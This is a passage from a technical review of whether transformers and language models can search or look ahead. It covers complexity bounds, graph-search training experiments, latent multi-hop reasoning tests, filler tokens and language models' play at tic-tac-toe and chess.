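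In the main test case, an object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the model must name its final orientation after $n$ rotations applied in order. This is equivalent to multiplication in the group $A_5$. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a fixed-depth network's accuracy on long inputs can be essentially no higher than 1 in 60. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write down the running result were right every time at lengths up to 128. When the written results were erased, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing.

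They also found that in a single pass, without written steps, networks with two, four and eight layers correctly tracked about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. That is far more than one rotation per layer, presumably because rotations can be combined in pairs, like the eight numbers above. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many steps ahead a network can calculate, and 26 layers do not necessarily correspond to 26 plies.

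### The tic-tac-toe case

The tic-tac-toe board has a fixed size, so the theorems about growing inputs don't apply. The game has 5,478 reachable positions and lasts at most nine plies.

Start with exhaustive search. Lay out in parallel all $9!=362{,}880$ orders in which the players could fill the board, and score each one by the first line completed. (Letting play continue after a win is harmless, since it can't change who completed a line first.) Then back up the minimax values. A player with $k$ empty squares to choose from has $k$ values to compare, which takes $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ two-input max or min steps. From the last ply to the first, $k$ runs from 1 to 9, and the total is

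$$\sum_{k=1}^{9}\lceil\log_2 k\rceil = 4+3+3+3+3+2+2+1+0 = 21.$$

The position from the first section, with six squares empty, needs only $3+3+2+2+1+0=11$ steps. Building the layout and scoring it take a few more. For example, checking whether a player holds any of the eight lines takes five steps, two to combine the three squares of each line and three to combine the lines.

Twenty-one successive comparisons is very little beside the thousands of steps in the Gemma bounds, but by the argument above that comparison doesn't prove that a transformer can play perfectly. A lookup table does, because one can write down its weights. Describe each square by three numbers, for X, O and empty, of which one is 1 and the others 0. Give the network one hidden unit for each position $P$, with output

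$$h_P=\max(0,\;m_P-8),$$

where $m_P$ is the number of squares on which the board in front of the network agrees with $P$. The output is 1 if all nine squares match and 0 otherwise. Connect each unit to the best move in its position, and the network never makes a mistake. An earlier layer has to gather the nine squares into one vector, which attention can do by averaging.

A lookup table for tic-tac-toe takes at most 5,478 hidden units, fewer if it leaves out finished games. Gemma 3 1B, a very small language model, has 6,912 in every layer. Its units use a smoother activation function than the table's, so the table wouldn't transfer unchanged, but a single layer is wide enough for all of tic-tac-toe.

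Limited depth therefore doesn't prevent perfect play here. Even a network of two or three layers, which wouldn't look ahead at all, could avoid the losses in the previous section, so a shortage of layers can't explain them.

On larger boards, the first obstacle to exact search is the width a network would need, rather than its depth. Connect Four offers at most seven moves per turn and lasts at most 42 plies, so backing up the whole tree takes at most $42\times3=126$ steps. But seven choices at each of 42 plies give about $3\times10^{35}$ lines of play, far too many for a network to lay out in parallel. A practical search program saves work by using the lines it has already examined to decide which ones to skip, and this makes the computation serial. A network of realistic width would have to save work too, and a fixed number of layers may well then rule out exact search as the board grows.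 Looking a few plies ahead and judging the result approximately, as Shannon proposed for chess, is much less demanding.

### Representable is not the same as learned

A transformer can represent perfect play if some setting of its weights would produce it. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to improve predictions on its data, but it is not guaranteed to reach any particular setting.

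He and colleagues found a clear example of the gap. One of their multiplication tasks uses a different group of 60 elements, $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$, for which a constant-depth circuit provably exists, so the highest achievable score is 100%. Transformers trained to answer without written steps reached only 25% at length 128. They had learned the part of the answer that can be found by counting, and they guessed the rest. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that a single pass could not do the task.

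Training might likewise fail to produce the tic-tac-toe table. Its weights are easy to write by hand, but training favors forming the unit for a given position only if that position appears in the data and predicting the correct move lowers the error. Search is also hard to learn because its parts are of little use separately. A layer that represents the possible replies doesn't reduce the error until a later layer compares them. Researchers have trained transformers to search small graphs to find out how often training overcomes this difficulty.

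## Transformers trained to search small graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are connected by arrows, called edges. Finding a route along the arrows from one vertex to another is about the simplest search there is, because there is no opponent and the prompt contains the whole graph. Experimenters can generate as many graphs as they like, so a failure can't be due to scarce data. They can also label the vertices at random to prevent a model from succeeding by memorising answers.

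### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) reported the best-known failure in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. In their graphs, several arms of equal length lead away from a start vertex, and the goal is the tip of one arm. Here is a small example:

```
     3 → 5 → 2
   ↗
 7
   ↘
     1 → 8 → 4
```

The prompt lists the six edges in random order, then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 4. The model has to write the path 7, 1, 8, 4. The only difficult step is choosing between 1 and 3 after 7. The two vertices have no distinguishing features, so before writing either one, the model has to trace back from 4 to 8 to 1 or follow both arms to their ends.

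Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token of the answer from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. When it has to predict 8, its input already contains the path so far, 7, 1, so it only needs to find the edge that starts at 1 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. They argue that networks learn the cheat quickly, after which only the first step of the answer can still teach lookahead. That step is hard to learn because a solution with even one error does no better than guessing. If the solution chains $l$ operations and training has to find each among $C$ candidates, only one of the $C^l$ combinations gives the right vertex.

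Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (which is not a transformer) on 200,000 examples. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with $d$ arms, they chose the right arm about one time in $d$, no better than chance. When Bachmann and Nagarajan filled in the first step with a random neighbour of the start, the models nearly always followed that neighbour's arm to its tip, whether or not the goal was there.

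Training on the path in reverse, from goal to start, made the task easy even for networks trained from scratch, because only one arrow leads into each vertex on the way back. These networks could therefore learn to trace the arm when the data spelled out each backward step. Mamba is not a transformer, so its failure is further evidence that the problem was the training objective rather than the transformer architecture.

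A more familiar criticism of autoregressive models is that their errors accumulate. At an error rate of 1% per token, about 87% of 200-token answers contain a mistake. But a model that fails this way may have a good plan and make mistakes only in carrying it out, which software that checks and retries could correct. The model has no such plan on the path-star task, because its first step is already a guess.

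### Small changes that make it learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent the solution, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the arm length. The follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), asks whether ordinary training can find it. Frydenlund first reproduced the failure with an endless supply of fresh examples on graphs of only nine vertices. Several small changes then made small graphs learnable, each without the others:

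- hiding some of the earlier answer tokens during training
- picking the goal at random along the arm, so that it isn't always the tip
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- listing each arm's edges in order from the centre, which helps because a token in these models can only use information from earlier tokens

Moving the goal is the most informative of these changes because the cheat still works for every vertex after the first, but the training data now includes easier versions of the same problem. Some examples need only one or two steps of tracing, and a network that has learned those can build on them to solve longer ones. Frydenlund concludes that the cheat isn't the only cause of the failure, and that the original task lacks these intermediate problems.

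Another experiment suggests that choosing between arms was not the main difficulty. Frydenlund had models begin by listing each arm's first vertex together with its tip. They learned to write one member of the first pair, but in 76 of 80 training runs they failed to learn the rest. One end of an arm determines the other, so the models had no choice left to make, yet they still couldn't follow the arm to its other end.

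None of these changes kept working as the arms became longer and more numerous. The largest graphs tried had five arms of 15 vertices. Frydenlund also cautions against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search, which limits what these results can show about games.

Changing what the network predicts also helps. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on two-armed stars to predict the next token and the one after it. With 500,000 examples, these networks reached 100% accuracy, while networks trained only on the next token stayed at 50%. Both kinds wrote one token at a time at test time, so autoregressive output does not explain why the networks trained only on the next token failed.

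For a simplified two-layer network, Huang and colleagues prove that the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, after which the second layer can find the vertex whose arrow points there. On binary trees, where the path branches at every step and copying is useless, networks trained on next-token prediction did begin to learn but still lagged in most settings. The benefit varies a lot by task. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy on 3-SAT logic puzzles from 10% to 87%, but on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, only from 60% to 65%. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that such objectives made networks worse at predicting the next token.

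Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, found a different limit of next-token training. They trained networks on paths through a single fixed graph. The prompt gives only a start and a target, so the network has to store the graph in its weights, which is closer to how a language model would learn a game from records. The networks learned which edges exist and which vertices had appeared on the way to which targets, but they did not combine paths. Suppose the data contain A→B→C and C→D→E, and no other path to E. Such a network is likely to fail when asked for a route from A to E. Increasing the number of layers from one to six did not remove the problem.

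Wang and colleagues trace this to the loss. At vertex $i$ on the way to target $j$, the prediction that minimises training error is

$$P(\text{next}=k)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{N_{i,j}},$$

where $N_{i,j}$ counts how often the training paths to $j$ pass through $i$, and $N_{i,j,k}$ how often they then continue to $k$. If $k$ never appeared in that role, giving it any probability makes the training error worse, even when it leads to the target. Predicting further ahead may help here too, since *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) credits that objective with capturing routes of several joined steps.

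### A search procedure that training found

Despite its title, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) contains some of the clearest evidence that a transformer can learn to search internally. Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and asked only for the next vertex on a path to the goal. The networks had to answer in a single forward pass.

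Performance depended on the training graphs. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly when the goal was five steps away. Saparov and colleagues then built a "balanced" set, with goals at every distance up to 20 steps and extra edges that make simple rules of thumb fail. After training on 883 million examples from this set, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on held-out graphs of up to 41 vertices, including random and star graphs.

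To see how it works, take a start vertex 1 with two arms, 2→3→4→5→6 and 7→8→9→10→11, and let the goal be 6. The network has to choose between 2 and 7. At each vertex it stores the set of vertices reachable from there, and each layer merges sets that overlap:

| Vertex | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
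| 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

In the third layer, vertex 2 already has 4 in its set and adds everything that 4 can reach, which brings in 5 and 6. The goal is now in 2's set but not in 7's, so the answer is 2. All vertices update at the same time, and their reach can double at every layer, from one step to two to four, so $k$ layers can cover $2^{k-1}$ steps. Because the network compares several lines this way, it is searching and not only looking ahead.

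Saparov and colleagues tested this account by altering attention weights and inputs one at a time to find which operations the answer depended on. Across 2,000 graphs, the merging procedure accounted for almost all of the trained networks' answers and did not appear in an untrained network. The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. Six layers are more than these graphs require, so training did not require every merge to be as large as possible. The smaller merges probably explain why a network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing further.

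The "struggle" in the paper's title refers to larger graphs. As Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum graph size, fewer of their 14 random starting points produced a network that learned the task, until almost none did. Larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Networks needed fewer layers when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up, but training still became harder as graphs grew.

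That last result depends on which steps the network writes. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), transformers with a long enough scratchpad always correctly determined whether a path existed in graphs of 5 to 35 vertices.

### Able to do it, unable to find it

Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long problems, while Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the length fixed. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) separated the two situations by training each model on stars of a single arm length and asking only for the first vertex, which makes the Clever Hans cheat impossible.

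A small transformer trained from scratch learned arms of three steps but failed abruptly at four, and adding layers did not help. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are at least thousands of times larger, reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could only prompt, reached seven. Their criterion was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

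The large models never beat guessing when fine-tuned directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps. Yet models fine-tuned on shorter arms did better than chance on arms of up to eight steps, so they could execute a computation that training at that length had failed to produce. Results from teaching the steps explicitly support the same conclusion. Models trained to write out the backward trace solved 20-step problems after only 20 updates. By gradually removing the written steps, Xu and colleagues got the small transformer to perfect accuracy at six silent steps with two arms, twice as many steps as it had learned by itself.

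As with the multiplication task in the previous section, a low score after training does not necessarily reflect a limit of the architecture. Here, a better sequence of examples was enough to raise the score.

### What has been proved about learning

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi published *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, with computer-checked proofs. The title combines results about different things. For lookahead, they construct a transformer with $k\geq3$ layers that checks before each move whether the goal lies within

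$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps. That is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten, the same doubling that Saparov and colleagues found in trained networks. But Ma and Sojoudi chose these weights by hand, and their proof about learning doesn't cover them.

Gradient descent provably learns depth-first search in a two-layer network that writes out the search one vertex at a time. The first layer and much of the second are fixed in advance, so training adjusts only the weights that determine where the second layer attends. The training data are relabelled copies of one small graph with a worked search through it, the starting weights must satisfy particular conditions, and the proof treats training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, the error falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of vertices, which is a strong form of generalisation from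 a single example graph. However, this result applies to search written in the output, and the paper gives no comparable proof that training produces search carried out internally across many layers.

### When an opponent picks every other edge

All of these tasks are about whether some route exists, but in a game the opponent chooses half the moves. *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (2023) describes the graph version, in which two players take turns moving a token along the edges. One tries to bring it to a goal vertex, and the other tries to prevent that. This is minimax with two outcomes, where the first player needs a move that wins against every reply.

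In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, a network that only merged reachable sets could not distinguish the corner move, which loses for O, from the side move, which draws. Both moves threaten to complete a line, so a win for O is reachable after either one. To distinguish them, the network has to evaluate each move by X's best reply, which is the minimising step.

That step also breaks the simple doubling. If A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C, and one merge joins the two facts. But a player can rarely force one particular later position. Usually the player can only force the game into one of several positions, with the opponent choosing which, and needs a good continuation from each. The obvious method works back one ply at a time, so its depth grows with the number of plies rather than its logarithm. This matches what is known in complexity theory, where reachability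 is in NC but minimax over a graph of positions, as far as anyone knows, is not. Tic-tac-toe is too short for this to matter. Still, a network that has learned to find paths has not necessarily learned to play games. It would also have to generate the legal moves itself, because a game prompt doesn't list the edges.

Games have one advantage over the path-star task. A finished game passes through positions at every distance from the end, so a collection of games contains wins in one ply, blocks in two and forks in three or four. Saparov and colleagues had success with a similar mixture of short and long problems. The mixture helps only if the recorded players found the right moves, since a model trained to predict the next token learns bad moves as readily as good ones.

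Training on the quality of moves avoids that problem. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on single moves, then had it play whole games from an empty board. Before training, the model forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves. Afterwards it forfeited none of 154, and 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal by minimax. It still lost 84 games to stronger models, and it could have chosen many of the optimal moves by following good rules instead of looking ahead.

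## How far general models reason without writing anything down

The transformers that learned to search graphs had trained on huge numbers of examples of that one task. A general language model doesn't get such specialized training before it plays a game, so its lookahead depends on how many dependent steps its ordinary training lets it take in one forward pass. Researchers have mostly measured this with trivia and arithmetic, where the number of steps is easier to control than in a board game.

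### Keeping the reasoning inside the network

The basic test is a question that takes several steps, which the model must answer without writing anything else first. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, or hops: Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Experimenters usually show the model a few solved examples beforehand. Where the interface allows, they also begin the reply with "Answer:", so that the model can only continue with the answer.

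A model may still write out its reasoning in its ordinary output when its reasoning mode is off. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), for example, compares Qwen3's tic-tac-toe play with the mode on and off, but in both cases prompts the model to give its move after its reasoning.

An answer of several tokens also takes several passes. If the answer is the chess move e2e4 and the tokenizer splits it into "e2" and "e4", the model chooses the piece in one pass and its destination in the next, with the piece already in the input. It could pick the piece by a rule of thumb and calculate only when choosing the destination. So, strictly, only the first token of an answer tests a single pass, and only if that token separates right answers from wrong ones.

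Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, designed a test around the first token of a model's reply. A typical item tells the model to do an unrelated task in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The reply is scored only on its language, which is normally clear from the first word or two. GPT-4.5 did best of 18 models, getting 74.7% of 4,000 items correct.

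The foreign language was always the right choice, so a model that switched to it whenever the prompt mentioned it would have scored 100%. In a reversed version, where English was always right, the models averaged 86.5%, and Hagendorff and Fabi conclude that shortcuts probably played no major part. This is convincing only for the better models. If a model's choice of language has nothing to do with the problem, its two scores add up to about 100%. Adding the average reversed score to Llama 4 Scout's 11.5% on the main test gives 98%, while adding it to GPT-4.5's main score gives 161%.

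A model may also answer correctly without working through the steps. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may say the United States only because that name often appears near hers in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) kept only questions whose starting point (such as Johansson) and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. For each model, they counted only questions where it knew both individual facts, and excluded any it still got right with the person removed from the question. Without these precautions, scores were about three times as high.

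On Yang and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. The 7.6% average is misleading because the unstated middle step is a year in 96% of the questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o got 5.7% of those right, but 84.5% of the questions where the middle step was a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because they saw those facts together more often in training.

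### Longer chains and newer models

Those models date from 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested later ones on easy competition mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could immediately answer about half of the problems that take a person around three and a half minutes. The length of problem that models could answer at this success rate had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates for a typical AIME participant. If they are all too high or too low by the same factor, the three-and-a-half-minute figure is wrong, but the doubling time is unaffected.

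A mathematics problem has no fixed number of steps, so Greenblatt also wrote questions that require chaining facts together. One asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is number 34, the 34th state was Kansas, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro got this three-hop question right. The table gives scores with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

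| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, managed 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro's 34% is far above that, but Opus 4's 7% is barely above it. Missing knowledge explains little of the failure, at least for Opus 4.5, which knew 99.7% of the individual facts and solved 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in writing.

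The Gemini scores are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong and capped replies at 20 tokens, but still put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Greenblatt did not search training documents for the answers, though an odd pairing like selenium and a state motto is unlikely to occur in any.

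Adding one dependent step to a question can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In January 2023 Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that language models would remain bad at combining facts without written reasoning, and proposed two test questions. The first is uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in 128 out of 128 attempts. The second is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, since 76 + 6 = 82. This sum is easier, but the model must then recall which element has that number. Opus 4.5 got it right in none of 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it.

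### When the facts are new

Experimenters can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. The models learned from some texts that Russ is married to Hay, and from separate texts that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They could combine the two facts in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without first writing out any steps.

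One possible reason is the order of the layers. A pass can use "Hay" to look up a birthplace only if the layers that store the marriage come before those that store the birthplace. But if training placed facts at random, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by training only its earlier layers on the marriages and only its later ones on the birthplaces, but the model still failed.

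The same model succeeded when the facts were presented differently, scoring above chance when both were in the same training document or in the prompt among ten decoy sets. It also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other real. For example, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the language's creator immediately. Across 17 such datasets it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. It could recall only about 65% of the real facts, so it answered roughly three in ten of the questions whose real fact it could recall. No existing text could link an invented person to these answers, so the model must have taken both steps internally.

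It is still unclear why models fail to combine two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the name Hay, but not to represent it in a form that a later layer can use for another lookup. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the model's success with Scala, which had already appeared in many contexts in its training data.

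### Filler tokens and repeated questions

On a set of 907 easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy when answering immediately from 45% to 51%. The filler's content hardly mattered, since dots gave 50% and dummy Latin text gave 51%. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%.

A transformer's computation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, where information moves only up and to the right. Meaningless filler text adds columns, which can help by giving the network more places to work on different parts of a problem at the same time. It adds no rows, so opaque serial depth barely changes. If a filler column has computed a fact by layer 20, the answer's column can use it from layer 21 on, no sooner than if it had computed the fact itself.

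Repeating the question also gives the network extra columns. Each token in the second copy can also attend to the whole question, while a token in the first copy can attend only to the words before it.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined this grid in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models. One task was to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). In DeepSeek V3, the first number was readable mostly at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still there and only the sum was missing.

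Filler also raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. The intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, so the extra columns seem to make each step more reliable without allowing a longer chain.

A reader proposed a simpler explanation for Greenblatt's results. The prompt had described the filler as extra space for the model to process the problem, which may have hinted that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tried other framings with Opus 4.5 and found that they made almost no difference as long as the filler was there.

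Brauer and colleagues supply better evidence against the objection that filler is only a hint to try harder. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. They also ran DeepSeek V3 on one question while replacing its activations at the filler tokens with those from a run on another question. The other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Such a hint would not explain this result, because it would not carry the answer to a different question.

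Prompt effects may still account for part of the gains. Counting in scrambled order helped about 10 points less than counting in the normal order. Without solved examples, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%, close to the 85.7% it reached with ten examples and five copies. Greenblatt could not explain why repetition can substitute for examples.

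### From chains to branches

These tests are harder than a board game in one respect, because the model has to recall each fact from memory. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated it, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Difficulty recalling facts therefore explains a good deal of the failure at four hops, though the number of steps also matters. A game prompt contains the position, so the questions with tables are a better comparison than those without. Xu and colleagues also put their graphs in the prompt, and GPT-5.4 reached seven steps on them.

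In other respects a game is harder. Each hop has one right result, whereas a player has to compare moves. The tests do include simple comparisons, as when GPT-4.5 worked out which of two sums was larger and acted on the result, but none nests one comparison inside another, as minimax does. A game prompt also doesn't contain the boards that arise later. To reject the corner in the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, a model has to find X's forced reply at 7, represent the board with that mark added, and notice two open lines. That is about three dependent steps, and the side square needs a similar check. The results on tables and equations suggest that a recent model can manage a chain of this length. These tests don't measure whether it can run such chains for two moves at once and compare the results.

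How much a model works out internally also seems to depend on whether it is about to reason in writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to extract the final answer from models' activations early in their written reasoning. On almost all tasks, the extracted answers were less accurate than the ones the models gave when they had to answer directly. A model that is about to work something out in text apparently leaves much of the computation until then, so its early activations can understate what it could do in a single pass.

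### Chess with reasoning switched off

Direct tests on games are scarce. *LLM Chess* (2025) reports a clear separation between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but these are mostly separate models that differ in more than their written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) allows up to a million tokens of output per puzzle, so models can reason in writing. The most useful data come from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a website that lists some models both with reasoning and with "no thinking". Its ratings work like Elo, with a player that makes random moves fixed at 400.

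| Model | No thinking: rating (games) | No thinking: cost per game | Reasoning: rating (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (59) | $0.21 | 1430 (39) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (68) | $0.89 | 1072 (62) |
| GPT-5.4 | 172 (8) | $0.02 | 1148 (30) |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 (20) | $0.06 | 378 (38) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 (30) | $0.52 | 1010 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 (9) | $0.41 | 1174 (5) |

Every model did worse without reasoning, and four of the six were rated below the random player. They could be rated this low even if their legal moves were no worse than random, because under the rules chessbenchllm describes, a second illegal move forfeits the game, and the random player never makes one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose a legal move at the first attempt 93% of the time. If its errors are independent and the rule applies over the whole game, as in official chess, it would forfeit about three in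 four games of 40 moves. With reasoning, it chose a legal move at the first attempt 99.7% of the time and would forfeit fewer than one in a hundred. Much of the difference in rating may therefore come from illegal moves, which a player can avoid without looking ahead.

GPT-5.2 with "no thinking" cost over 40 times as much per game as GPT-5.4, even though a bare move is only a few tokens. It probably wrote out a good deal of reasoning in its ordinary output, so its rating of 645 is weak evidence of how well it plays when it answers immediately. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 results come closest to testing that, but they cover only 28 games in total.

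A much older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, does far better. It dates from 2023 and has no reasoning mode, yet it has a rating of 1643 over 118 games, and 99.6% of its moves were legal. It rates higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning and about level with Maia-1100 (1628), a chess network trained to play like human amateurs. So the low ratings in the table can't reflect a general limit on language models that answer immediately. The rating alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct looks ahead or has only learned good patterns.

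## Whether missing game data explains weak play

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess at about the level of an average amateur without writing any reasoning, yet language models of its generation lost at tic-tac-toe. One explanation is that a model's strength at a game depends on how many records of that game are in its training text and how well the recorded players played. If so, the size of the game tree should matter little, whereas a player who relies on search should find the game with the smaller tree easier.

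### Chess and tic-tac-toe in 2023

Records of chess games are plentiful. For one experiment in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in a single month. OpenAI researchers disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games, restricted to players rated above 1800. OpenAI has not said the same of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its training data seems likely to have included a similar collection.

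People seldom write down games of tic-tac-toe, but the game has so few positions that even a tiny share of the web could cover them all many times over. Scarce data can therefore explain weak play only if the recorded games are also badly played. They may be, since many players are children, and a model trained on games in which O takes the losing corner learns to take it too. Nobody outside the AI companies can check this, because the companies don't publish counts of such games.

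Chess results from the period are consistent with this. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the moves of a game so far, in standard chess notation, and let it continue the text. It made no illegal moves over a few thousand moves. Ruoss and colleagues report that it had a Lichess rating of 1755 against other programs. In their tests, it also solved 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 56.1% for AlphaZero's policy network, which was trained by self-play and tested without its usual search.

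In Carvalho and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 always moved first at tic-tac-toe and won at most 53% of its games against a random player. A random player who moves first would win about 58%. GPT-3.5 therefore did far worse at tic-tac-toe than at chess, even though tic-tac-toe has a far smaller game tree. The hypothesis predicts this order, and the result makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5's chess play came from a general ability to search.

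However, notation or the chat format could account for some of the difference in play. The tic-tac-toe player was a chat model that received a board drawn in characters, while the chess player was a related model that continued a list of moves.

Carlini also ran a test within chess that avoids this problem. The same position can arise from many different games, so Carlini took puzzle positions and used a program to construct other legal but absurd games that led to them. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved about half as many puzzles when given the absurd histories. Only the resemblance to real games had changed, since the board, notation and game tree were the same.

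Carlini offers two explanations. The model may infer from the strange moves that the players are weak, and then predict weak moves. Or the strange moves may cause it to track the board incorrectly, so even a good search would start from the wrong position. Another example fits only the first explanation. When White played the "Bongcloud", a joke opening in which the king moves out on the second move, the model replied with the same joke, one of the worst moves available. People often reply this way. The board is easy to track after two moves, so the model was probably predicting a common human reply rather than looking for a strong move.

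### Chess in later models

GPT-4 had also trained on chess records, yet Carlini reports that it could not finish a game without a few illegal moves, so having the records is evidently not enough for strong play. Dynomight (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, found that most later language models were terrible at chess and traced this mainly to the chat format. A model chooses good moves when it simply continues the text of a game, but plays much worse when the same task is presented as a conversation. With careful prompting, Dynomight got GPT-4o close to the older model's level, which suggests that the chat models had kept at least some of what they learned from chess records.

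*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models from 2025 in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, one of a family of small networks that learned by imitating 12 million human games. Maia-1100 scored 2220 on ChessArena's own rating scale. The best language model, o3, scored 1948, and a player that picked legal moves at random scored 1524. Most models needed a list of the legal moves to play at all. Given that list, GPT-4.1 scored 1686 when it could reason in writing and 1583 when it had to answer immediately, which is not clearly better than random. A small network trained on the right game records thus beat far larger ones with much broader training, as the data hypothesis predicts.

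Newer models play above this level. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. Maia-2200, which imitates much better players than Maia-1100 does, is rated 2037 on the same scale. Both language models reasoned at length before each move, and their makers have not said how much chess they trained on, so the improvement could come from better data, better written reasoning or both.

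The largest recent comparison comes from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where language models play each other. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The models received the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model lost if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. The ratings below compare only these models, with the weakest set to zero.

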